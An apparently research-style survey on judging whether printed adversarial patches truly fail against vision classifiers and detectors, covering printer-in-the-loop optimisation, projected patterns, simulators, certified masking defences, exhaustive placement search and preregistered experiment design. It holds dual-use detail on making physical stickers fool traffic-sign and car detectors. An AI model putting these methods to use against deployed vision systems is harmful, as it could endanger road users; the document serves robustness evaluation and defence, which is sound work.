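Two further tests could separate the printer's effect from the camera's. Researchers can scan the print and paste the scan into the digital image, which tests the printer without the target camera. They can also photograph the pattern on a screen, which tests the camera without the printer. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* used a screen this way, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. If the pattern works on the screen but not on paper, the printer is the more likely cause. The screen test is only approximate, because a screen emits light and has its own range of colours.

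The loss can also differ between designs. Woo and Lee found that patches laid around a car worked best digitally, while patches on its roof worked best when printed. The patches around the car were strips only 20 centimetres wide, so blur may have damaged them more.

### Optimising through the real printer and camera

The clearest way to test whether a printing loss comes from the search is to include the printer and camera in the search. The difficulty is that no formula describes how a photograph changes when the attacker edits the file, so there is no gradient to follow. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. If d stands for printing, photographing and cropping, the model receives d(x + δ), where x is the original image and δ the attacker's change. At each step, the researchers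 printed the current images, photographed them and computed the model's loss on the photographs. To update δ, they replaced d(x + δ) with

x + δ + C,

where C is the measured difference between the photograph and the file, held constant for that step. In effect, they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file would brighten the same pixel in the photograph.

They attacked ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on six randomly chosen photographs. They printed the images on a colour laser printer and photographed the prints with a hand-held iPhone, using markers on the page so that software could flatten and crop each shot. The attack could change every pixel slightly, over 12 steps. Without an attack, the classifier labelled five of the six images correctly, both digitally and in print. The table gives the number it still labelled correctly after each attack.

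| Largest change to a pixel | Digital attack, unprinted | Digital attack, printed | Attack through the printer and camera, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

At a limit of 4/255, a change too small for people to notice, the classifier's accuracy was 0% when the attack search used the real printer and camera. Both attacks had the same printer, camera, classifier and limit on the change, so the digital attack failed in print because of its search. The sample is tiny, and a gap between three of six and none of six would arise by chance about 9% of the time, but a similar gap appeared at both higher limits.

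The experiment changed whole images on a flat page, not a patch on an object, and it did not vary the distance. The attack was also tuned to the printer and camera used in the test. The result shows that even a faint pattern can still work after being printed and photographed, but not that such a pattern would work on a road.

The patterns tuned to the printer and camera worked less well as digital images than when printed and photographed. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the classifier still labelled three of the six digital images correctly. Anyone who screened designs digitally before printing might have discarded patterns that worked in print.

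Measured by the loss, the physical attack remained much weaker than the digital one. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Imperfect cropping shifted some pixels and made the gradient inaccurate, which is a problem with the search. The printer and camera also restrict which pixel values can reach the model, which could be a real barrier to the attack. Repeating the experiment with better alignment would show how much of the gap each explains.

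Patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, showed a similar pattern. A detector's average precision was about 45% with a plain green panel in the scene. Patches optimised by pasting them into images lowered it to only 38.7% once the simulator rendered them on the panel. Patches optimised through the simulator's own rendering lowered it to 0%. Both attacks ran for 500 steps and could use any colours, so here too the pasted patches failed because the search missed effective patches that were available to it.

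The shortcut does not always work. The decal team used a version of it for rounding colours to the nearest ink, and the optimiser got stuck. An attack that fails even with the real chain in the loop is better evidence of a barrier than an ordinary failed attack, but the search still needs checking.

Printing a new page at every step is slow, so Biton and colleagues used a projector. Their system projects a pattern onto the object, photographs the result, updates the pattern and repeats. In one attack on YOLOv3, the detector's confidence in a stop sign was 1.00 with a printed patch and 0 with the projected pattern. Outdoors, a different attack reduced another detector's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0.

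The researchers changed the medium as well as the search, so the better search may not be what recovered this loss. A projector can brighten a surface in ways that ink can't, and its light spills over the rest of the scene. The projected patterns altered the images about four times as much as the printed stickers did, by a standard measure of total pixel change. The missing comparison was to project the digitally optimised patterns. If those had failed, the improvement would have come from the search, and if they had worked, it would have come from the light. A plain projected square would have served as a control.

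The distance results also call for some caution, because the attack worked best where the detector was already close to failing. In tests on a model car, the projected pattern reduced the detector's confidence by a median of 0.65% at half a metre and 76.53% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without the pattern.

### Moving cameras and simulators

Field tests with a moving camera are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use simulators for the last stage of testing. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) combined the graphics of a game engine with a second renderer that supplies gradients. It sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimiser. In 14 of these, the detector missed the object even without an attack. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the detector's accuracy score for the object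 below 0.5, which happened in 40 of the other 86. The attack succeeded in 78% of cases with a fixed, raised camera but in only 20% with a camera flying past.

In a separate test, Phute and colleagues optimised one car texture for the fixed, raised camera at noon. From that position, it reduced the DETR detector's score to 0 in all nine weather conditions. With moving cameras, the score was between 0.76 and 0.95. This is poor evidence that camera movement prevents the attack, because the texture was never optimised for the moving views. In the sampled combinations, where the optimisation did cover the camera's path, attacks succeeded in 65% of tight orbits around the object and 45% of wide ones. Those attacks involved other objects and settings, but they suggest that optimising for the moving camera would restore some of the attack's effect.

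The weather result also has to be compared with its control, a texture of random noise. The noise reduced the score to 0.10 or less in five of the nine weather conditions, even though DETR always found the car in its ordinary paint. In those five conditions, almost any strange texture might have hidden the car.

A null result in a simulator can be as ambiguous as one on a road. None of the ten attacks on fire hydrants succeeded, and Phute and colleagues describe hydrants as robust. But they also note that the simulator applies textures differently to different objects, so the same perturbation limit may have allowed a smaller visible change on some of them. Each search was also short, with at most 80 gradient calculations.

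Whether a simulator can replace a field test depends on how well it reproduces real photographs. ALLUDE's results come entirely from simulation. But Yuan and Zhang reconstructed seven real scenes in 3D from photographs, placed the patches in the reconstructions, and compared the results with matched photographs of the printed patches. The overall success rates agreed to 99.30%. A simpler method, which pastes a flat patch onto an image and warps it to imitate other views, reached 93.54%.

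The second figure shows why overall agreement is a poor test of a simulator. The simpler method looked fairly accurate on average, but it predicted high success in close views from a steep angle, where the real patches almost never worked. Researchers should check agreement separately for each range of distance and angle. Yuan and Zhang calibrated their method with matched photographs, so it may be less accurate in scenes without them.

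A null result from a simulator is stronger evidence when the simulator's errors favour the attack. The decal team's simulator had no motion blur and only clear weather, both of which should make an attack easier. If a strong search fails under those conditions, it will probably fail outdoors too. The same failure is much weaker evidence if the simulator is harsher than reality, for example because it renders printed colours too dull. Before relying on a simulated null result, researchers should photograph one patch that works and one that doesn't from several distances and angles, and confirm that the simulator reproduces both outcomes.

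## What would establish a real barrier

A claim that a barrier exists needs an upper bound on r*, the highest error rate that any permitted object could cause. Failed attacks cannot provide this bound, but a mathematical proof can, as can testing every option when the attacker has only a few. The limits of cameras also rule out some attacks, but fewer than one might expect.

### How a patch certificate works

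*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides a widely used patch certificate. The defence can be added to any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, because a mask that hides the whole patch removes the attacker's influence. The patch could be anywhere, so the defence tries masks all over the image.

The defender first chooses the largest patch to guard against. If that patch is p pixels wide and the masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be

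m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. Every possible patch position then lies entirely under at least one mask. For a 32-pixel patch on an image 224 pixels wide, a 6 × 6 grid needs masks 64 pixels wide, spaced 33 pixels apart.

The defence labels an image in up to three steps:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and record the classifier's label. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every possible second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
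3. If no minority label passes step 2, return the majority label.

To certify a clean image with a known label, evaluators check that the classifier labels it correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If it does, no patch of the chosen size can make the defence return a wrong label on that image.

In the proof, at least one mask hides the patch completely, and the classifier is right under that mask, so the 36 labels cannot all be wrong. A wrong minority label cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch still produces that label whichever second mask is added, so step 2 returns it.

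This covers every pattern, including one designed for that photograph by an attacker who knows the model and the defence. A photograph that fails the check is not necessarily vulnerable, because a classifier can make a mistake when two large masks cover the image and still resist every patch.

### The best certified results

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass the check. Xiang and colleagues reached 62.1% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described their method as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image.

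*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures on ImageNet, with 75.5% for a 2% patch and 74.0% for a 3% patch. Its defence uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the labels disagree, the defence returns a label that occurs exactly six times.

The four theorems in *CertMask* concern where to put the masks, not whether this voting rule is safe, and the rule seems to have a gap. If a patch on a picture of a dog caused exactly six of the masked images to be labelled "cat" and left the rest labelled "dog", the rule would return "cat". Such a patch may be hard to design, but a certificate has to exclude it. The *CertMask* figures may therefore reflect a weaker guarantee. Xiang and colleagues obtained a similar 74.3% from an older masking method that only has to detect an attack, not recover the correct label.

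The best recent result for traffic signs comes from Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They applied the PatchCleanser defence to a German traffic-sign dataset, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. An ordinary classifier reached only 4.8% certified accuracy, because a single mask can hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Training the classifier on masked images raised certified accuracy to 60.0%.

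Saxena and colleagues also attacked the defended classifier with digital patches, and it labelled 85.7% of the images correctly. Its accuracy against the strongest possible patches therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. For the roughly one in four images that make up the difference, either the attack was too weak or the certificate was too conservative. A weak attack is quite plausible, because the researchers optimised their patches against the classifier without its defence.

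### From image pixels to a physical sign

Suppose evaluators photograph a clean sign from many independent viewpoints and certify 60% of the photographs. If a sticker changes only the pixels that the certificate allows, it can cause errors in at most 40% of those views. Apart from sampling error, that establishes a barrier at τ = 50%, even though the remaining 40% have no guarantee.

The difficulty is keeping a physical sticker within the certified area, because the sticker looks larger as the camera approaches. The table combines the ImageNet results of Xiang and colleagues, who set up their defence separately for each patch size, with the distance at which a 20-centimetre sticker would reach each size. The distances are for a camera that shows a one-metre-wide object as 100 pixels wide from ten metres away, and a classifier that examines a 224-pixel window of the picture.

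| Patch width | Share of the image | Certified accuracy | Distance to the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 pixels | 1% | 66.4% | 9.1 m |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 62.1% | 6.3 m |
| 39 pixels | 3% | 59.0% | 5.1 m |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 46.1% | 3.1 m |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 20.5% | 1.8 m |

A certificate for a 2% patch would cover this sticker at 6.3 metres or more, but not closer. The defender can certify against a larger patch, but that requires larger masks, which lower certified accuracy at every distance.

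Many systems instead crop the picture to the sign and resize it, which keeps the sticker's share of the image roughly constant as distance changes. The sticker can still be too large for the certificate. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the crop, a 2.4% patch is less than 12 centimetres wide. A 20-centimetre sticker takes up about 7% of the crop, so the certificate does not apply to it at any distance.

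Whether a certificate applies also depends on the sticker's shape and orientation. Rotating a square sticker by 45 degrees makes the upright square needed to contain it 1.4 times as wide. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. Splitting a 2% patch into two separate squares lowered certified accuracy from 63.2% to 45.8%. One of the attacks that hid stop signs from YOLO in 2018 used two stickers, so a certificate for a single patch would not have applied to it.

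The proof also assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays the same. A bright sticker can change the camera's automatic exposure, while blur and image compression can spread its colours beyond its edges. Evaluators can allow for the blur by certifying a slightly larger patch, but a change in exposure affects the whole picture.

Even if the sticker matched the certificate perfectly, the certificate would apply only to the defended classifier, so it could not explain why an attack failed on a detector with no masking defence.

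A deployed car also doesn't know whether the sign in front of it is clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that earlier masking methods cannot certify an image in which a patch is already fooling the underlying classifier. Their own method can, but its certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images was 35.1% for a patch only 16 pixels wide. This limitation matters less for a barrier claim, because evaluators in a laboratory can photograph the clean sign.

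### Testing every option

When the attacker has few choices, evaluators can test them all. Suppose the attacker has one fixed sticker and can choose only its position and angle on the sign. A grid of 50 × 50 positions and 36 angles has 90,000 cases. Photographing each case once, at ten seconds per photograph, would take more than ten days of continuous work. A simulator that processes 1,000 images a second could test every case from 1,000 viewpoints in 25 hours, and evaluators could then photograph the worst placements on a real sign.

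However, the grid leaves gaps. If positions are one centimetre apart and angles ten degrees apart, a placement can be up to half a centimetre from the nearest grid point in each direction and five degrees from the nearest angle. To draw conclusions about placements in these gaps, evaluators must assume a limit on how quickly the error rate can change with position and angle, which is called a Lipschitz assumption.

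Suppose that moving the sticker by one centimetre changes the error rate by at most four percentage points, and turning it by one degree changes the rate by at most one point. The error rate between grid points can then exceed the rate at the nearest grid point by at most

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 1 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

If the two assumed limits hold and the worst case on the grid has an error rate below 41%, no placement reaches 50%. Evaluators can estimate the limits by testing extra placements between the grid points, but those tests could also miss a narrow spike in the error rate. The measured rates also need a margin for sampling error.

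Two studies give good reason to worry about spikes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, shifted and rotated whole images and found that a classifier's loss had many separate peaks. Gradient methods often got stuck on a minor peak, while a grid of 775 combinations found far more errors, reducing one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76% to 31%. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images. When the attacker could only roll the camera, a gradient attack did no better than random search, but a global search based on a Lipschitz assumption found more damaging angles at every limit tested.

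For digital images, it is possible to close the gaps between tested values completely. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) noticed that many slightly different rotations produce exactly the same image once a computer rounds the pixel positions. They therefore needed to test at most 95,496 angles to cover every rotation between −2 and 2 degrees on an image 299 pixels wide. If a system passed at all of those angles, this proved that no rotation in that range would fool it on that image. They verified an average of 31.7% of images across the systems and transformations they tested.

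At that density, there could be more than 200,000 different images between two neighbouring angles on a ten-degree grid, though most of them may not matter. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations gave only slightly lower accuracy than a coarser one. The error rate of a physical sticker may also change more smoothly than the result for a single image, because it averages many views. But a real camera adds noise, so the same placement never gives exactly the same picture twice, and the rounding argument does not carry over.

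Exhaustive search also becomes impossible when the attacker can design the sticker. Even a crude 10 × 10 grid of squares in eight colours has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible designs. A complete search over the placements of one sticker can therefore support a barrier claim about that sticker, but not about stickers in general.

### What a camera cannot record

No search can recover printed detail that is too fine for the camera, but this limit rules out particular patterns rather than attacks as a whole. With the camera described above, one pixel covers about ten millimetres of a sign ten metres away. A checkerboard of one-millimetre squares would look plain grey, but one with 50-millimetre squares would still look like a checkerboard. An attacker who knows this will use the larger squares. Very fine patterns can also occasionally affect the image, because regular stripes close to the width of a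 pixel can show up as broad false bands.

The coarse patterns that remain can be enough for an attack. Some digital attacks have changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. The patterns can also be faint. In a driving simulator, Xu and colleagues limited a patch to changes of at most 8/255 in any pixel, and it cut a detector's average precision from about 43% to 4%.

A resolution limit is more useful when combined with a certificate. Once a sticker is far enough away to fit inside the certified patch, the certificate covers everything the attacker could print on it. Without a certificate, evaluators still have to show that none of the coarse patterns the camera can still resolve works.

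### Theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples

Other theorems show instead that, under certain conditions, every classifier must have adversarial examples. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel. In a cube with many dimensions, any region that fills at least half of the volume is close to almost every other point. So if a classifier assigns a given label to no more than half of all possible images, most images are close to one with a different label.

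One version of the theorem limits the number of pixels an attacker can change, which makes it the closest to a patch attack. Take a random image from a class. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or would do so after a change to at most k pixels, is at least

1 − 2U exp(−k²/n).

Here n is the number of pixels, and U is the highest density of the class, which measures how tightly its images cluster. If the images were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1.

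For a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels with U = 1, changing 388 pixels, less than 1% of the image, would be enough for at least 90% of images. But a class with U = 1 would look like random static. If every pixel in a class stayed within half of its possible range, U would be at least 2ⁿ, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until the attacker could change about 83% of the pixels. Real photographs are highly structured, so the theorem may guarantee little for them.

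Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. They note that adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute, which is an extreme form of the search explanation. They also prove that enlarging an image by repeating its pixels does not change its underlying vulnerability, once the permitted change is scaled to match, so high resolution is not the fundamental cause of adversarial examples.

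Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption. They suppose that a smooth function turns a list of d random numbers into each image. Smooth means that a change of a given size in the numbers changes the image by at most L times as much. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for at least

1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²))

of them, a change of size η is enough to alter the label. With η = 2L, this comes to 83%. The typical size of an image, on the same scale, is about √d. If L is 1 and d is 10,000, a change of about 2% of the image's size would therefore be enough for most images. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two accurate classifiers must share many of these adversarial changes, which helps to explain why some attacks transfer.

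Their theorem applies to any classifier, including human vision. If small changes do not fool people, then the theorem's assumption that natural images come from a smooth function of many random numbers is wrong. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) makes its assumptions about the network instead of the images, but it covers networks with random weights rather than trained ones.

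Even if all these assumptions held, the theorems would not show that a printable attack exists. They allow a different change for every image, anywhere in the image. A sticker has to confine its changes to one area, use colours the printer can produce and work from many viewpoints with a single design. Successful digital attacks do not show that a printable attack exists either, because a sticker can produce far fewer images than editing pixels can.

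### Covering the sign

If the attacker has no limits, no barrier is possible, and r* is 1 for every model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Knocking it down would be "100% successful", work in any light and from any angle, and require no knowledge of machine learning.

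A barrier claim therefore needs a stated limit on the attack. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this limit should reflect what a real attacker would need to do, such as keeping the sign recognisable or avoiding suspicion. The usual digital limit, on the total change to the pixels, is a poor measure of those needs. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but can change many pixel values.

For a stop sign, a usable limit might be one flat sticker up to 20 centimetres square, provided drivers can still read the sign from 30 metres. The size limit alone would not be enough for every sign, because a small sticker could turn the 3 on a 30 speed limit sign into an 8. A model that read the sign as 80 would be making the same mistake as a human driver.

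## An experiment that separates the explanations

A single failed attack can have several explanations. To separate them, researchers can repeat the attack while varying the model, the attacker's access to it, the stage at which they test the pattern, and the effort they put into the search.

### The four factors

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Target | The suspect model, which resisted the original attack; a reference model that printed patches already fool |
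| Access | White-box; transfer from a surrogate |
| Stage | Digital (pasted into photographs, in any colours); simulated (printable colours and varied views); printed |
| Effort | 1, 10 and 100 times the computation of the original search |

These settings give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, or cells. The 12 printed cells use the best patches from the matching simulated cells.

Varying one factor at a time can mislead. Suppose a white-box attack and a transfer attack both fail at the original effort, which suggests that access to the model makes no difference. With 100 times the effort, the white-box attack might succeed while the transfer attack still fails. Researchers would see this only by varying access and effort together.

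The reference model should resemble the suspect model as closely as possible. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests transfer between robust and non-robust models of the same architecture, which helps separate the effect of robustness training from that of the architecture. It also scores every model on the same inputs, keeping only those that all the models handle correctly without an attack. To find a reference detector, a team could start with the results of Lian and colleagues, who simulated 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors, and then confirm the detector's weakness with a printed attack.

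Everything else should stay the same from cell to cell, which is easy to get wrong. An early version of *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* compared two patches that turned out to differ in their task, optimisation budget and batch size. A later version replaced them with a pair that matched on all 17 recorded settings except the ink colours. Each cell also needs several runs. On Swin-T, the printer's measured colours did slightly better than the digital palette in a single run but slightly worse on average over three.

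The same team's attacks on ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T show how crossing two factors helps. The table gives each patch's success rate minus that of an unoptimised decal, in percentage points.

| Patch optimised on | Effect on ConvNeXt-T | Effect on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Swin-T | 6.0 | 5.6 |

On each model, the white-box patch beat the transferred one, so access to the target model helped. Both patches also did better on ConvNeXt-T than on Swin-T, which suggests that Swin-T is harder to attack whichever model the attacker starts from. With one run per patch, the smaller differences may be noise.

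*RobustBlack* (2024) varied both the target model and the attack budget. Without access to the models' parameters, its attack succeeded on 81.08% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 2.56% against an adversarially trained version, even with four times the budget. *RobustBlack* concludes that a limited budget did not cause the low success rate. That conclusion is reasonable for this attack and this range of budgets, but a fourfold increase is small, and the experiment did not test a white-box attack with the same increase.

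When the budget grows, the attacker should also try other search methods, not just run more steps. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) scored sets of digital attacks by how close they came to the strongest known results. The scores rose steadily as the budget grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, and the best combination of attacks changed with the budget.

### Which cells to run first

Few teams will need all 36 cells. The order below starts with the results that could make the others pointless.

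1. **Attack the reference model in print, with white-box access and the original effort.** Also print a patch already known to work on that model. If the known patch fails, the equipment or scoring is at fault. If it works but the team's own patch fails, the attack is at fault. In either case, stop and fix the problem.
2. **Attack the suspect digitally and in simulation, with white-box access and increasing effort.** This requires no printing. If the attack fails even digitally at 100 times the effort, try it on a problem known to have a solution before going further.
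3. **Print the best patches for the suspect.** If one reaches the threshold τ and does so again in new photographs, stop, because there is no barrier.
4. **Run the transfer cells.** They matter if the original attack was a transfer attack, or if the practical concern is attackers without access to the model.
5. **Look for an upper bound.** If every attack on the suspect has failed, see whether a certificate or an exhaustive search can cover some or all of the attacker's options.

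The team should also decide in advance when to stop increasing the effort. One reasonable rule is to stop when a tenfold increase adds less than three percentage points to the success rate for each of two different search methods. If the success rate is still rising at 100 times the original effort, the team should report that the search was incomplete.

A reviewer who can request only two more results should ask for a printed attack on a reference model and a white-box attack, with ten times the effort, on the model being evaluated.

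### How to read the results

| Result | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails on the reference model too | The equipment or the attack is at fault | Test a patch already known to work |
| The white-box attack works on the suspect but the transfer attack fails | The original attacker lacked access | Report the two results separately |
| Success on the suspect rises with effort | The original search was too weak | Continue until success levels off, then try another method |
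| The attack works digitally but not in simulation | Printable colours or varied views defeat it, or they make the search harder | Remove one constraint at a time |
| The attack works in simulation but not in print | The printer or camera destroys the pattern, or the simulation is inaccurate | Include the real printer and camera in the search |
| The attack works on the reference model but fails in every suspect cell | There is a barrier, or the search does not suit the suspect | Run known-solution tests on copies of the suspect |
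| The attack fails in every suspect cell, all the controls pass and a certificate covers enough views | There is a barrier within the certified limits | Check that the camera meets the certificate's assumptions |
| A printed patch reaches τ on the suspect | There is no barrier | Confirm it in new photographs and stop |

Several of these patterns can appear together, since an attack can lack both access and effort. Some cells are too hard to be informative. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that most transfer attacks scored nearly 0% when they had to produce a chosen wrong label with very small changes, and it advises against using that setting as the main test. If an attack fails on the reference model only because the task is too hard, researchers should choose an easier task for both models.

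### An invented case

This case and all its numbers are invented. A company makes a warehouse vehicle whose software crops each photograph to the sign and reads it using a classifier with the masking defence described earlier. Researchers make a sticker using a surrogate model and put it on a "no entry" sign. The vehicle misreads the sign in 4 of 120 photographs with the sticker and 5 of 120 with a scrambled version of it. The company announces that stickers cannot fool its vehicle, and a second team tests the claim.

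The attacker may put one flat, square, printed sticker up to 15 centimetres wide on a 60-centimetre-wide sign, and workers must still be able to read the sign from eight metres. The camera stands two to eight metres away, at up to 40 degrees from straight on. The sticker works if the vehicle misreads the sign in at least 50% of views. The reference model is the same classifier without the masks.

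The team photographs each sticker four times from each of 30 poses. It expects a correlation of 0.5 between photographs from the same pose, so the 120 photographs are worth

120 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 48 independent ones.

With 48 independent photographs, an observed success rate of one third has a 95% interval of about 22% to 47%, and a rate of two thirds has an interval of about 53% to 78%. The team therefore decides to treat a rate of one third or less as below the threshold and a rate of two thirds or more as above it. If the rate falls in between, the team will add 30 more poses.

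**The results.** Both models read the sign correctly from every pose when there is no sticker. The team runs 17 of the 36 cells.

| Target, access and stage | 1× effort | 10× effort | 100× effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, white-box, digital | 97% | not run | not run |
| Reference, white-box, simulated | 83% | not run | not run |
| Reference, white-box, printed | 72% | not run | not run |
| Reference, transfer, printed | 38% | not run | not run |
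| Suspect, transfer, simulated | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Suspect, transfer, printed | 3% | not run | not run |
| Suspect, white-box, digital | 12% | 45% | 61% |
| Suspect, white-box, simulated | 4% | 19% | 21% |
| Suspect, white-box, printed | 4% | 16% | 18% |

A printed sticker fools the reference model in 72% of photographs, which shows that the equipment and the attack both work. On the suspect model, access seems not to matter at the original effort, since the simulated transfer attack succeeds 3% of the time and the simulated white-box attack 4%. At ten times the effort, the transfer attack succeeds 4% of the time and the white-box attack 19%. The original attack therefore failed partly for lack of access and partly for lack of effort.

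Even so, no printed sticker reaches 50%. The simulated success rate rises by two points when the search effort goes from 10 to 100 times the original, and a second search method reaches 20%. The digital attack reaches 61%, so stickers of this size can still fool the classifier despite the masks. Most of the drop in success occurs between the digital and simulated stages, where the team adds the constraints of printable colours and varied views.

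To estimate p, the chance of finding a working sticker if one exists, the team plants a different weakness in each of 20 copies of the suspect model, using triggers too large for the masks to hide completely. The team then repeats the same search and printing on each copy, and finds a working sticker for 5 copies at the original effort, 11 at ten times the effort and 15 at 100 times. Because planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, the team decided in advance to multiply these success rates by 0.8.

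| Step | p so far | Probability of a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | none | 50% |
| The original transfer attack fails | 10% (assumed) | 53% |
| The attack works on the reference model | 10% | 53% |
| The white-box attack fails at 1× effort | 20% | 56% |
| The white-box attack fails at 10× effort | 44% | 64% |
| The white-box attack fails at 100× effort | 60% | 71% |

Each probability is 1/(1 + (1 − p)). The team doesn't count the failures as independent, because a larger white-box search would probably find anything that a smaller one or a transfer attack would. Success on the reference model doesn't change these probabilities, because the 10% figure is already conditional on the equipment working.

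The final 71% is uncertain. With 15 successes in 20 planted cases, the 95% interval for p after the discount is about 41% to 73%, which puts the probability of a barrier between 63% and 79%. The formula also ignores how close the attack came to succeeding. A better sticker is more plausible if the one tested works in 18% of photographs than if it never works.

The team photographs the clean sign once from each of 240 poses. For 150 of these photographs, a certificate proves that the masking defence resists any square patch covering up to 2.4% of the cropped picture. Such a patch would be 9.3 centimetres wide on the sign, but the team claims only 8 centimetres, to allow for blur and imprecise cropping. With 95% confidence, at least 57% of views have this protection, so an upright 8-centimetre sticker can cause errors in at most 43%. For these stickers, the probability of a barrier is close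 to 100%, provided the sticker doesn't alter the rest of the picture, for example by changing the camera's exposure. It remains about 71% for stickers between 8 and 15 centimetres wide.

The conclusion depends on the threshold. The best printed sticker's 18% has a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%, so the same photographs would have ruled out a barrier if τ had been 5%. A team that chose its threshold after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion.

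### Fixing the plan in advance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to falsify. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim for a digital defence: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 of its range and the attacker has full white-box access. A claim about a printed patch must also specify the patch's size, colours and position. Yuan and Zhang's results showed that it must specify the viewing conditions too.

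A written plan also prevents researchers from choosing the scoring rule after they see the results. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports a test of one printed patch for bottles under four conditions. In two, the detector mislabeled the bottle. In the other two, it still reported a bottle but drew the box in the wrong place. The success rate is 50% if only wrong labels count and 100% if misplaced boxes count as well.

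Researchers who preregister a study deposit a dated plan before they see any results. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires them to list every variant and model they will test and to report all the results, including nulls. The paper notes that committing to three models and reporting all three provides far stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that worked. For a patch experiment, the plan would list the cells, the controls, and the rules for excluding photographs and for stopping.

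In a related field, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed public data on how much computation it takes to make text classifiers robust. It registered its protocol, analysis code and decision rule on a public site before examining the outcomes, and disclosed one deviation. But the data already existed, so readers have to trust that nobody had looked at them before registration.

*TARE* (2026), a study of defences against planted backdoors, includes all 25 of its preregistrations, with predictions and the results that would count against them. None is in an external registry, and the researchers typed the dates themselves. They also disclose six decisions made after data existed. In one, they excluded one of five runs after seeing its result, which changed an estimate from 10.67 points (interval −12.25 to 33.59) to 2.41 points (interval 1.50 to 3.33). This turned an inconclusive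 result into an apparently clear one. The researchers flagged every sentence that relies on the new estimate, so readers can discount it.

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), software engineering venues have adopted registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before the results exist. This suits null results because a venue can commit to publishing before anyone knows the outcome. As of December 2026, no registered report of a printed adversarial attack appears to exist.

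### Paying independent attackers

Researchers are poorly placed to break a defence they built, even when they try. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose designers had already tried attacks tailored to those defences. Attackers who would gain something by refuting a claimed barrier should therefore test it.

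Brown, Carlini and colleagues designed a contest like this for digital images in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). Attackers receive the trained model and all its code. The organisers publish the attacks every week and pay a small prize to the first team that breaks each selected defence. Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that survives 90 days, after the organisers have rerun every submitted attack. People associated with the contest may take part but cannot win prizes.

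The main contest seems never to have started. As of November 2025, its page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, still described the organisers as preparing to launch it, and the last listed warm-up entry was from December 2019. That entry scored 100% against all the warm-up's attacks, but those attacks were fixed in advance, and Brown and colleagues had warned that defences could pass by fitting them without resisting new ones.

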